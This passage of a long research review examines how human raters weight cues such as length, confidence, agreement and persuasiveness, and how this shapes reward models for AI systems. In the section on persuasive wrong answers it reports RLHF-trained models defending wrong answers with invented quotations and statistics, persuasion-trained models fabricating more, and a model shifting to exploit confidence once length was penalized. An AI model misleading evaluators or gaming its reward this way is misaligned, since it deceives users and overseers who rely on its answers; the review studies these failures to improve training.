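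Preferences also conflict between datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers to their own prompts, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in Anthropic's data. Developers often combine such datasets for training, and the resulting reward model may learn a compromise that matches no group's preferences. This can happen even if no rater makes a mistake, because people voting for fun and people paid to make an assistant harmless have different aims.

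Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learned from LMArena. They took the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest, where one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and swapped the labels so that the refusal counted as the better response. The reward model's accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, while its performance on other subjects hardly changed. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so the original 8.9 percent must reflect a consistent preference among the voters for responses the test counts as wrong, rather than random noise in the labels.

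Swapping the labels replaced the voters' standard with the researchers' own. That is easy to defend for toxic requests but would be harder for, say, political opinions. LMArena uses the same votes to score AI models. When Movva and colleagues recalculated those scores with the swapped labels, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points.

### How much raters differ

All the weights so far are averages over many people. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length averaged 0.23 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17 (both in standard deviations of a person's own ratings). If individual weights follow a bell curve, about 9 percent of participants preferred shorter responses. Participants also differed in how they weighted refusal language, coherence, informational density, and lists and headings. They hardly differed in their average weight on relevance,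 although that weight varied a lot from one conversation to the next.

Estimating any one person's weights is much harder, because participants had a median of only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights in each half, the two sets of estimates correlated only 0.02 on average. People may still have had stable weights. Six conversations contain so little information that even simulated participants with stable differences of the estimated size produced correlations of 0.04 or less. But the evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model. A method with fewer assumptions gave a range for length so wide that it included zero.

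The differences between raters barely mattered for predicting their choices. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8 percent of held-out pairs correctly. Adding information about the individual raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points at best. Stated priorities produced no detectable gain, and demographic information lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. A more flexible model of the whole group raised accuracy by 1.11 points without using any personal information.

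In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training models and asking people to judge them. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned to compare four models without knowing which was which. They chose the opening response from a model adapted to their own earlier ratings in 31.8 percent of trials, from a model trained on everyone's ratings in 28.5 percent, and from the model without this training in 22.0 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the pooled ratings.

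Data on an individual's preferences seem to be more useful when there are a lot of them and the question is one of taste. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had 60 readers each choose between two short literary passages 100 times. Models trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8 percent accuracy, and 15 choices were enough for about 70 percent. A model of the majority's choices reached 67.7 percent, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the models predicted different things. As in PRISM, what readers said about their tastes was of limited use.

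Personalizing only the weights that vary most also helps. In Community Alignment, raters differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this one weight for each rater, using 16 of the rater's conversations, improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 1.1 percent. Another option is to group similar people. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes fitting a separate model to each reader and then clustering readers by the textual features that matter most to them.

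AI judges are easier to describe individually than human raters. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights that predicted each judge's overall choices from its verdicts on separate attributes. The weights had a split-half reliability of 0.91 to 0.99, but different judges' weights correlated only 0.61 on average. The reliabilities are probably so much higher than PRISM's 0.02 because of larger samples as well as steadier judgment, since an AI judge can label as many pairs as a researcher wants.

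### Does the cue itself matter?

Every weight in these studies is an association, so raters who appear to reward length may be rewarding the information that longer answers usually contain. Chen and colleagues included informational density partly to capture this, but they measured it crudely, by counting numbers and capitalized words, and its weight came out slightly negative. In PRISM-X, a language model instead scored how specific each response was from 1 to 10. With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, the largest weight among the four traits Kirk and colleagues examined.

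The people in PRISM-X had all taken part in PRISM, and 92 percent of them agreed that what they had written in 2023 about their wishes for AI still held. A change in their standards is therefore an unlikely explanation for the different results. Measurement is a better one. When researchers measure information badly, a regression gives length some of the credit, as it did for the imaginary rater who judged only by specificity. Length did not lose all its influence in PRISM-X, however. With specificity and the other traits held constant, 100 extra characters still went with 15 percent higher odds of ranking first. (The language model's specificity scores may also have picked up other good qualities of a response.)

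An association can also be misleading about what raters think. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. Raters were probably penalizing irrelevance rather than environmental concern, since Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was generally irrelevant to what the user had asked, and 75 percent of the raters identified as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability when a user does ask about it because, as Movva and colleagues note, a feature doesn't have to cause raters' choices for a model to learn it.

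Training can then amplify whatever raters reward. The two PRISM-X models trained on PRISM ratings wrote longer responses than the other models and scored higher on specificity, sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and relationship-seeking (presenting oneself as a friend more than a tool). Participants rewarded all four, and each additional point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher.

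To isolate a cue's effect, researchers have to vary it and hold everything else constant. Screen position is the easiest cue to vary because nobody has to edit the text. Kirk and colleagues assigned the four models to random positions, so no position systematically had better responses. Position had a small but real effect. Participants gave the top rank to the model in the last position 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 23 to 24 percent for each of the other positions.

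To test the effect of length, researchers could write three versions of each of 200 ordinary answers: one with more words but no new claims, one with more claims in the same number of words, and one with more of both. Raters would score randomly assigned versions. Suppose that extra words alone raise the average rating by 1 point, extra claims alone by 5, and both together by 6. A regression on ordinary answers, where words and claims increase together, could give length a weight of nearly 6 if it left out the number of claims, even though the extra words themselves add only 1 point.

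The distinction matters for reward learning because a system in training can add words without adding claims. New labels on padded answers would mostly correct the reward model if raters give padding only 1 point, but not if they give it the full 6.

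## When raters weight cues wrongly

If raters do give padding an extra point, and padded answers are no more accurate than plain ones, that point is a mistake. Whether the five points for extra claims are also a mistake depends on how much extra claims improve an answer. A captured weight is wrong only to the extent that it differs from the weight that best predicts the criterion, so finding a mistake requires data on how the cues relate to both the raters' judgments and the criterion.

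A few studies have such data for confident tone, agreement with the user and persuasive argument. The best-known ones are from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are very weak by current standards, so their error rates are out of date. Later work has also changed how some of the results are interpreted.

### Confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarize news, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions made some responses cautious, as if the writer barely knew the topic, and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out responses that refused the request.

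| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. They treated confidence as a sign of accuracy, but in these responses it was at best unrelated to accuracy. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, too few to be sure that the confident responses were less accurate. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which may explain part of the difference.

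Complex language gave a different result. The researchers found errors in 18.6 percent of responses in complex language and 25.0 percent of those in simple language, but the crowdworkers found them at nearly the same rate in both (4.4 and 5.1 percent). If the gap is real, the crowdworkers gave too little weight to complexity as a sign of accuracy.

Reward models can have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When the correct answer carried the hedge, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent. The experiment doesn't show that this preference came from human labels, but training on labels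 like those from Hosking's crowdworkers would produce it.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, began with policy capturing. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then used a regression to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Users are often right, so we can't tell from this regression whether rewarding agreement was a mistake.

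In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues added a criterion, factual accuracy. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that corrected the user, with reasons, and one that agreed. To make the agreeing response persuasive, the researchers picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

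The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a response that agreed with the user higher than a correction with an explanation for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction had no explanation, the agreeing response scored higher 95 percent of the time across all misconceptions. So the model seems to have rewarded good explanations more than truth.

The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so a liking for flattery can't explain their errors. They had to judge skillful arguments on subjects they couldn't look up. Some of their errors reflect missing information more than wrongly weighted cues.

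Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to human preference data and separated appropriate agreement with the user's claim from inappropriate agreement. A language model labeled the validity of each claim and graded how much each response agreed with it. Its labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority on 92 percent of 299 test items. Each figure below is a margin, calculated as the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more than the other, minus the share in which it agreed less.

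| User's claim | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

By this standard, much of the preference for agreement is deserved. Raters in Anthropic's data favored agreement much less when a moral claim was invalid than when it was contested, as a sensible judge would. Voters on Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena) favored it more when the claim was invalid. Their margin for agreement also rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes claims, while the margin in Anthropic's data fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The margins don't hold length or politeness constant, so they may partly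 reflect preferences for other cues.

These results weaken the popular explanation that AI systems flatter people because raters like flattery. But a reward model can still learn to favor flattery from raters who choose correctly. If it is trained mostly on valid claims, agreement will usually coincide with approval, and a model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones will reward agreement with both. Its weight on agreement will then be wrong whenever the user is wrong. Flattery also has other causes. In the same study, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

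### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used rewards that imitated human judgment to train language models on two tasks with known right answers, answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

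| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Training barely improved the models' correctness. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. They also argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained models often contradicted themselves. Evaluators had apparently relied on consistency and evidence as cues, and after training both were poor guides to correctness. Haste doesn't seem to explain the result, because evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the untrained models'.

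The training behind these figures is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers, so convincing errors can fool careful people, but the study is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such errors. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

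A newer experiment suggests why persuasiveness is such an unreliable cue. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer quiz takers toward a right or a wrong answer. Persuasion toward right answers raised accuracy, and persuasion toward wrong ones lowered it. Humans arguing for wrong answers brought accuracy down to 62.4 percent, 7.8 points below that of people who took the quiz alone, and Claude moved people further in both directions. How well a persuasive argument indicates the truth therefore depends on what the writer is trying to achieve, and training for approval changes that aim.

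*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports a related effect in models trained with reinforcement learning to persuade a receiver using a fixed body of evidence, such as the record of an 1804 murder case. As training continued, the models made more obvious fabrications and became worse at recognizing their own.

### Deserved and undeserved credit for length

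The evidence on length is thinner, because researchers have seldom checked whether the longer answers that raters preferred were also better. The available evidence doesn't suggest that raters prefer length blindly. Hosking's crowdworkers gave longer responses higher scores only up to the point where repetition became a problem. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, annotators tended to prefer the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for removing the influence of length, acknowledges that the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero. Thorough explanations with evidence are longer than vague ones, and some users ask for detail.

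The benefit of correcting for length depends on how much of the rater's credit for length the developer removes. The rater described earlier gives specific claims a weight of 0.2 and length a weight of 0.6, while the weights that predict accuracy are 0.6 and 0.2. If the cues are uncorrelated, matching (G) is 0.60. Cutting the weight on length to about 0.07, a third of the weight on claims, raises matching to 1.00. Removing length altogether gives 0.95. But a correction that overshoots and leaves length with a weight of −0.2 gives 0.45, which is worse than no correction.

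Even removing a cue makes matching worse when the rater's weights are only slightly wrong. If the rater puts a weight of 0.6 on claims and 0.4 on length, removing length lowers matching from 0.96 to 0.95.

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models give credit for length itself by varying the length of correct answers. For each grade-school math problem, they generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words) and a padded correct answer of about 480 words. Padding should not change whether a reward model prefers the correct answer to the wrong one. An older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several of the newest models, by contrast, were more likely to reject a correct answer if it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to eliminate the preference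 for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

### Mistakes that raters share

Adding raters can help when their weights are wrong in different ways, but not when they all share the same wrong weights. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of the average judgment for two hypothetical groups of perfectly consistent raters, each with a matching of 0.6, on a task with a predictability (R_e) of 0.8. In the first group, everyone has the same wrong weights. In the second, each rater departs from the right weights in a different direction, unrelated to the others.

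| Raters averaged | Shared mistake | Individual mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 5 | 66% | 74% |
| 25 | 66% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 66% | 80% |

A reward model trained on many raters does this averaging by itself. Sharma and colleagues suggest aggregating more people's preferences as one remedy for sycophancy, but this would work only for the individual mistakes in the right-hand column.

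Agreement between raters helps distinguish the two groups. Raters' stable judgments correlate perfectly in the first group but only at 0.36 in the second.

The studies above suggest that raters share mistakes. Wen and colleagues report that their evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated 0.63 with each other and 0.49 with the truth. If the evaluators are interchangeable, averaging an unlimited number of them would raise the correlation with the truth only to 0.49 / √0.63, or 0.62. The gap between 0.62 and a perfect correlation comes from wrong weights they share or from information none of them had. Error rates also rose for most evaluators, including nine of the ten who judged programs, which suggests a common weakness, though ten is a small sample.

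Raters' mistakes about length are partly individual, since the weights Chen and colleagues estimated varied widely between people. If length should count for less than the average weight that pooling produces, the most accurate raters are in the minority and are outvoted.

### Correcting the reward model

One common correction trains the reward model to learn two scores, one for quality and one for length, which together predict the raters' choices. Developers discard the length score before training the AI system. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a design of this kind and proposes a related method for direct preference optimization. This method adds bias terms to the formula for the probability of each choice, so that training can attribute part of a choice to the annotator's bias.

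These methods assume that the part of a rater's preference that correlates with length doesn't reflect quality. This can't be checked from the labels alone. If longer answers contain more valid claims and the quality score measures those claims imperfectly, the length score includes some of the credit for them, which the developer then removes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results from training the reward to stay the same when irrelevant features vary than from a plain length penalty, but someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant.

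Correcting one error in a reward can also lead a model to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward from which they subtracted a penalty for every hundred tokens (word fragments). Responses became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Once length was penalized, the model apparently came to rely on another feature that the reward overvalued.

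The usual checks would miss this because developers typically test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of responses, where the correction removes the influence of length by design. The trained system then writes responses unlike those in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another cue or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in it. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to certify success. They recommend optimizing responses against the corrected reward, then measuring their correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together.

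Another approach uses pairs that differ in one cue only. Fein and colleagues ran a reward model on such pairs, for example the same answer with and without a hedge, and averaged its internal activations for each version. The difference between the two averages is a direction, p, that stands for the cue. If h is the model's activation for a new response and p has length one, the corrected activation is

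h′ = h − (p·h)p

This removes the part of h that lies along p. It reduced the influence of verbosity, hedging and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It shrank both the older model's preference for long answers and the newer models' dislike of them. Sycophancy was harder to reduce, probably because no single direction captures it, since agreeing with the user is a fault only when the user is wrong.

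Developers can also add training pairs that differ in only one cue, provided they know how that cue should affect quality. This is difficult with hedges, which should count in favor of a wrong answer but only slightly, if at all, against a correct one. If every new pair sets a hedged correct answer against a confident wrong one, the reward model may learn to reward hedging itself. It is safer to include hedged and confident versions of both correct and wrong answers, which requires a criterion for every item. When the cue is a matter of taste, such as friendliness, the pair may have no correct label.

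### Rubrics, experts and tools

A rubric tells raters what to look for and sometimes how much each item counts. For it to work, its author has to know the right weights, and raters have to be able to judge each item. Hosking and colleagues found that asking people to check for listed errors before giving an overall score made almost every type of error count more in that score, so a checklist can shift raters' weights. But it doesn't ensure that they notice the errors. The crowdworkers who missed most of the factual mistakes in confident responses were using such a list. They also marked off-topic responses as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false, so a bad overall impression had affected their ratings of separate items.

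Rubrics can introduce wrong weights too, especially when an AI judge writes and applies them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a judge turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small model to score well on them. After 1,000 steps, rubrics that emphasized a value produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played it down. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this; among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Still, "supportive" seems a harmless criterion, and it does harm only when the answer ought to disagree with the user.

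People who hire experts as raters assume that experts' judgments track the criterion better than ordinary raters' do. This is plausible for checking facts, but the meta-analytic evidence described earlier found that experts weighted cues more consistently while their weights matched the criterion's no better. Experts may also apply the standards of their profession. A physician might mark down a simple explanation for omitting qualifications that matter only to other physicians, even though a patient would understand and follow it. This would overcorrect for laypeople's neglect of accuracy, and because specialists train alike, they would share the mistake.

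Tools that help raters check claims have a clearer advantage, because a rater who knows that a date is wrong doesn't have to judge its accuracy from the tone. But raters have to use the tools, and telling Hosking's crowdworkers to search the web didn't get them to find most of the errors. The tools also have to check what matters. Wen's evaluators could run programs on tests they wrote themselves, and in a pilot study they wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all of an evaluator's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of them but only 27 percent of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues found limit what these results imply about normal training. Still, raters can overcorrect by giving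 full credit to whatever passes the check and undervaluing everything the check leaves out.

### Editing learned weights

Developers can show people what a model has inferred from their choices and let them correct it, instead of changing the raters. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a system for this in *From Weights to Words*. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named qualities, such as privacy in moral dilemmas or emotional depth in films. The system then learns how each quality appears in the numerical representation of an option.

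After each choice, the person sees statements of what the choice seems to imply, for instance that they love emotionally rich films. In one version they affirm or remove each statement, and in another they can change "love" to "like", "indifferent" or something more negative. The system then fits the person's weights to their choices as usual, but with an added penalty

(μ/2) × Σ (θ_k − θ̄_k)²

Here θ_k is the fitted weight on quality k, θ̄_k is the weight that the person's edits imply, and μ sets how much the edits count. When μ is zero, the system ignores the edits, and as μ grows, they override the choices.

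Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Restricting the model to the named qualities improved its predictions of choices that weren't used to fit it. Edits could improve the predictions further, and participants preferred the resulting profiles and considered their predictions more accurate.

Both experiments used the person's own later choices as the criterion. That is a good standard for films and a defensible one for moral dilemmas, where people arguably have the authority to say what matters to them. But it can't reveal a mistake that a person makes every time. Someone who trusts confident answers will confirm that they like confidence, and the model will then predict their next misjudgment more accurately. People may also delete a true inference because it sounds bad. A rater embarrassed to see "prefers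 long answers" might remove it, even though length was a useful sign of detail.

Neither experiment involved AI responses. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the first stage of the method to AI responses, 15 named qualities captured only 6 percent of the variation between options, compared with 14 to 17 percent for dilemmas, films and wines. So much of what a rater might want to correct would never appear on the screen.

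### Training raters

Psychologists have studied three kinds of feedback that might teach people better weights. Outcome feedback gives the right answer after each judgment. Cognitive feedback describes the judge's own weights ("you count length three times as heavily as specific claims"). Task information describes how the cues relate to the criterion ("in this set, confident medical answers were wrong as often as cautious ones").

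In their meta-analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in 163 learning environments, which averaged about 100 trials each. Achievement rose by an average of 0.18. The product of matching and consistency (G·R_s) rose by 0.20 overall, by 0.35 where people received task information, and by 0.28 where they received no feedback. After allowing for the groups' different starting levels and other differences, they still found that task information improved the product, but they reported no clear effect of it on achievement. They found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive feedback helped.

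People learn little from being given the right answers in an uncertain task, because good judgments often turn out wrong and bad ones right. This makes single outcomes a confusing guide to how the cues should be weighted. Earlier studies that Karelaia and Hogarth cite found outcome feedback useful in simple tasks with two cues, and sometimes harmful under uncertainty. Most of these experiments used a handful of numerical cues, so the result may not fully apply to rating prose. Raters probably learn more from a factual error they can see and understand than from a number.

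This suggests that developers should measure the criterion on a sample of pairs and tell raters which cues to trust, instead of only marking their choices right or wrong. The sample has to resemble the responses the raters will judge. If it comes from an older model whose long answers were mostly padding, raters will learn to mark down long answers from a newer model whose long answers are better. Because all raters get the same guidance, wrong guidance would replace their individual mistakes with a shared one.

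People can learn a rule for comparing behavior. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had participants compare short routes of a vehicle on a grid, where each move took away a point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. One rule is to prefer the route that has collected more points so far. Another is to prefer the route that departs least from the best possible decisions. A detour for a coin can look good by the first rule but bad by the second.

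For both target rules, showing participants the quantities behind the rule brought their choices close to it, and so did training them in the rule. Rewording the question also moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules and settings. Displaying the quantities isn't practical in real preference collection because, unlike training and rewording, it requires knowing the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal.

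The experiments measured how well raters' choices conformed to a rule the researchers had chosen. They therefore show that raters' weights can change, while Karelaia and Hogarth's results concern whether the weights move toward the truth. Training also transferred poorly. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people rules in one setting and asked them to apply them in another, their choices didn't conform to one of the rules at all, possibly because the participants were tired. A developer who trains raters on medical answers should test them again, on pairs with known answers, before giving them legal ones.

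## When the task itself is unpredictable

When task predictability (R_e) is low, even a faultless rater will often choose the worse response, because the two responses don't contain enough information to determine which is better.

### Four causes

Low predictability has at least four causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What would settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is ambiguous | A user asks for "the population of Georgia" | Asking whether the user means the country or the US state |
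| Nobody can check the facts in the time given | Two legal memos cite different precedents | A search, or more time |
| The outcome lies in the future | Two analysts' reports predict different interest rates | Waiting |
| Users want different things | A long and a short answer to the same question | Knowing who is asking |

Ambiguity is easy to miss when one reading seems obvious. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* gives the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". If a user wants a fantasy story that opens with this sentence, the rater can't be sure whether the bird or the cage should talk.

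In the first three rows of the table, there is a single right answer, but the rater lacks information about it. When users want different things, each user may have their own right answer, but a reward model whose input doesn't identify the user gives a response the same score for everyone.

A developer can sometimes raise R_e by giving raters new cues. Suppose the visible features of a response predict its accuracy with an R_e of 0.5. A search tool adds a new cue, the share of claims that published sources support, which has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy and none with the visible features. Because the new cue is uncorrelated with the others, the squared correlations add, and R_e rises to √(0.5² + 0.6²), or 0.78. The faultless rater's accuracy rises from 67 to about 78.5 percent. Running a program on test inputs can give raters more information in the same way.

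Real raters gain less from their tools if, like Hosking's crowdworkers and Wen's evaluators, they don't fully use them. Searching also doesn't help when a prompt has two readings or concerns an event that hasn't happened yet.

### Why raters disagree

Disagreement between raters is some evidence of which causes are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs were diverging, compared with 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

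The researchers then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair could have several causes, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

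The other four categories concern safety, capabilities and refusals. The largest of them reached 20 percent in MultiPref, but none exceeded 4 percent in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites the study for the claim that plain annotation error accounts for fewer than 25 percent of cases. That figure may be too low, because the categories describe how the responses differ, so a careless choice between a long and a short response would look like a disagreement about length.

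Carelessness and wavering could also produce a lot of disagreement. If raters depart from their usual choice 20 percent of the time, as the retests suggest, four raters with identical tastes would split on 59 percent of pairs. MultiPref's 39 percent isn't directly comparable because it leaves out slight preferences, but the calculation shows that disagreement alone is weak evidence of different tastes.

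In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 fell into separate clusters, with a gap between them, for 28.2 percent of responses. This is weak evidence that annotators belong to groups with different tastes, because correctness ratings formed separate clusters almost as often (27.8 percent), and correctness should depend much less on taste. With only a few ratings per response, some gaps will also appear by chance.

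*TASTE* (2026) provides a different test for camps. Two panels of five professional designers compared images from four AI systems on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The test counts cycles, in which most designers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle on about 21 percent of prompts, but the observed rates were between 6 and 15 percent. *TASTE* concludes that the designers share a weak common ranking with individual noise, and that this rules out camps.

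That conclusion is too strong, because a low cycle rate is compatible with a simple split between, say, people who like plain designs and people who like ornate ones. If five designers split into two camps, each with its own fixed ranking, the larger camp wins every vote and no cycle can occur.

The designers agreed more on whether an image rendered the requested text correctly (an average correlation of 0.22 between their rankings) than on color harmony (0.10). A dataset of research reports shows a similar contrast between checkable and subjective questions. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports, with three experts per pair. Two experts chose the same report 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs.

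Agreement by topic was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life, and 0.348 for the arts. These figures appear to be kappas, which measure agreement beyond chance. If experts choose each of the two reports about equally often, the figures correspond to raw agreement of about 75, 74, 69 and 67 percent. Lv and colleagues attribute the higher agreement on law and science to those topics being easier to verify. This is plausible, though the reports on those topics may also have differed more in quality.

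Some parts of the procedure lowered agreement and others raised it. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors and kept the two best for each question, which made the choices harder. But they also admitted only annotators who matched at least 80 percent of the reference labels on practice pairs, and told them which qualities should take priority when a choice was close. Experts given no such guidance might have agreed less without being any less accurate.

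### Does agreement cap a reward model's accuracy?

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4 percent, their measure of how well people predict each other's choices, as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. A good model could exceed it, because a person who predicts another person's choice adds noise that a good model wouldn't.

Suppose all the experts share one stable judgment, and their noise is independent and normal, as in the invented example of the fifty raters. We can then work out how often a perfect model of the shared judgment would match a single expert's label:

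1. Agreement of 71.4 percent implies a correlation between two experts' impressions of sin(π × 0.214), or about 0.62.
2. Both impressions contain noise, while the model's prediction doesn't. The model's correlation with one expert's impression is therefore √0.62, or about 0.79.
3. By the arcsine formula, the model matches that expert's choice on 1/2 + arcsin(0.79)/π of pairs, or about 79 percent.

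A model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If 90 percent of experts would choose report A from a pair, two experts drawn at random agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that picks A matches a random expert 90 percent of the time.

The ceiling depends on how the noise varies from pair to pair. If all pairs are equally hard, and each expert matches the shared judgment with probability p, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.714 and the ceiling is about 83 percent. *TripScore* (2025), a paper on rewards for travel planning, assumes equal noise for labels with three categories and converts agreement of 71.7 percent into a ceiling of 83.9 percent. For experts drawn at random from one pool, the ceiling is at least the agreement rate of 71.4 percent, and equals it only if the experts are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair. A model that is also told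 whose label it has to predict could do better still if some of the disagreement comes from stable tastes.

Simulations confirm that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) had two simulated annotators with the same noisy rule each label half of 1,000 training items. A simple classifier trained on these labels agreed with the annotators at a kappa of about 0.35 on new items, while the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.16. The classifier could also exceed the annotators' agreement when they had different thresholds, but it could fall below it when the researchers withheld a variable that the annotators used. The paper cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems, across six papers, whose performance exceeded human agreement.

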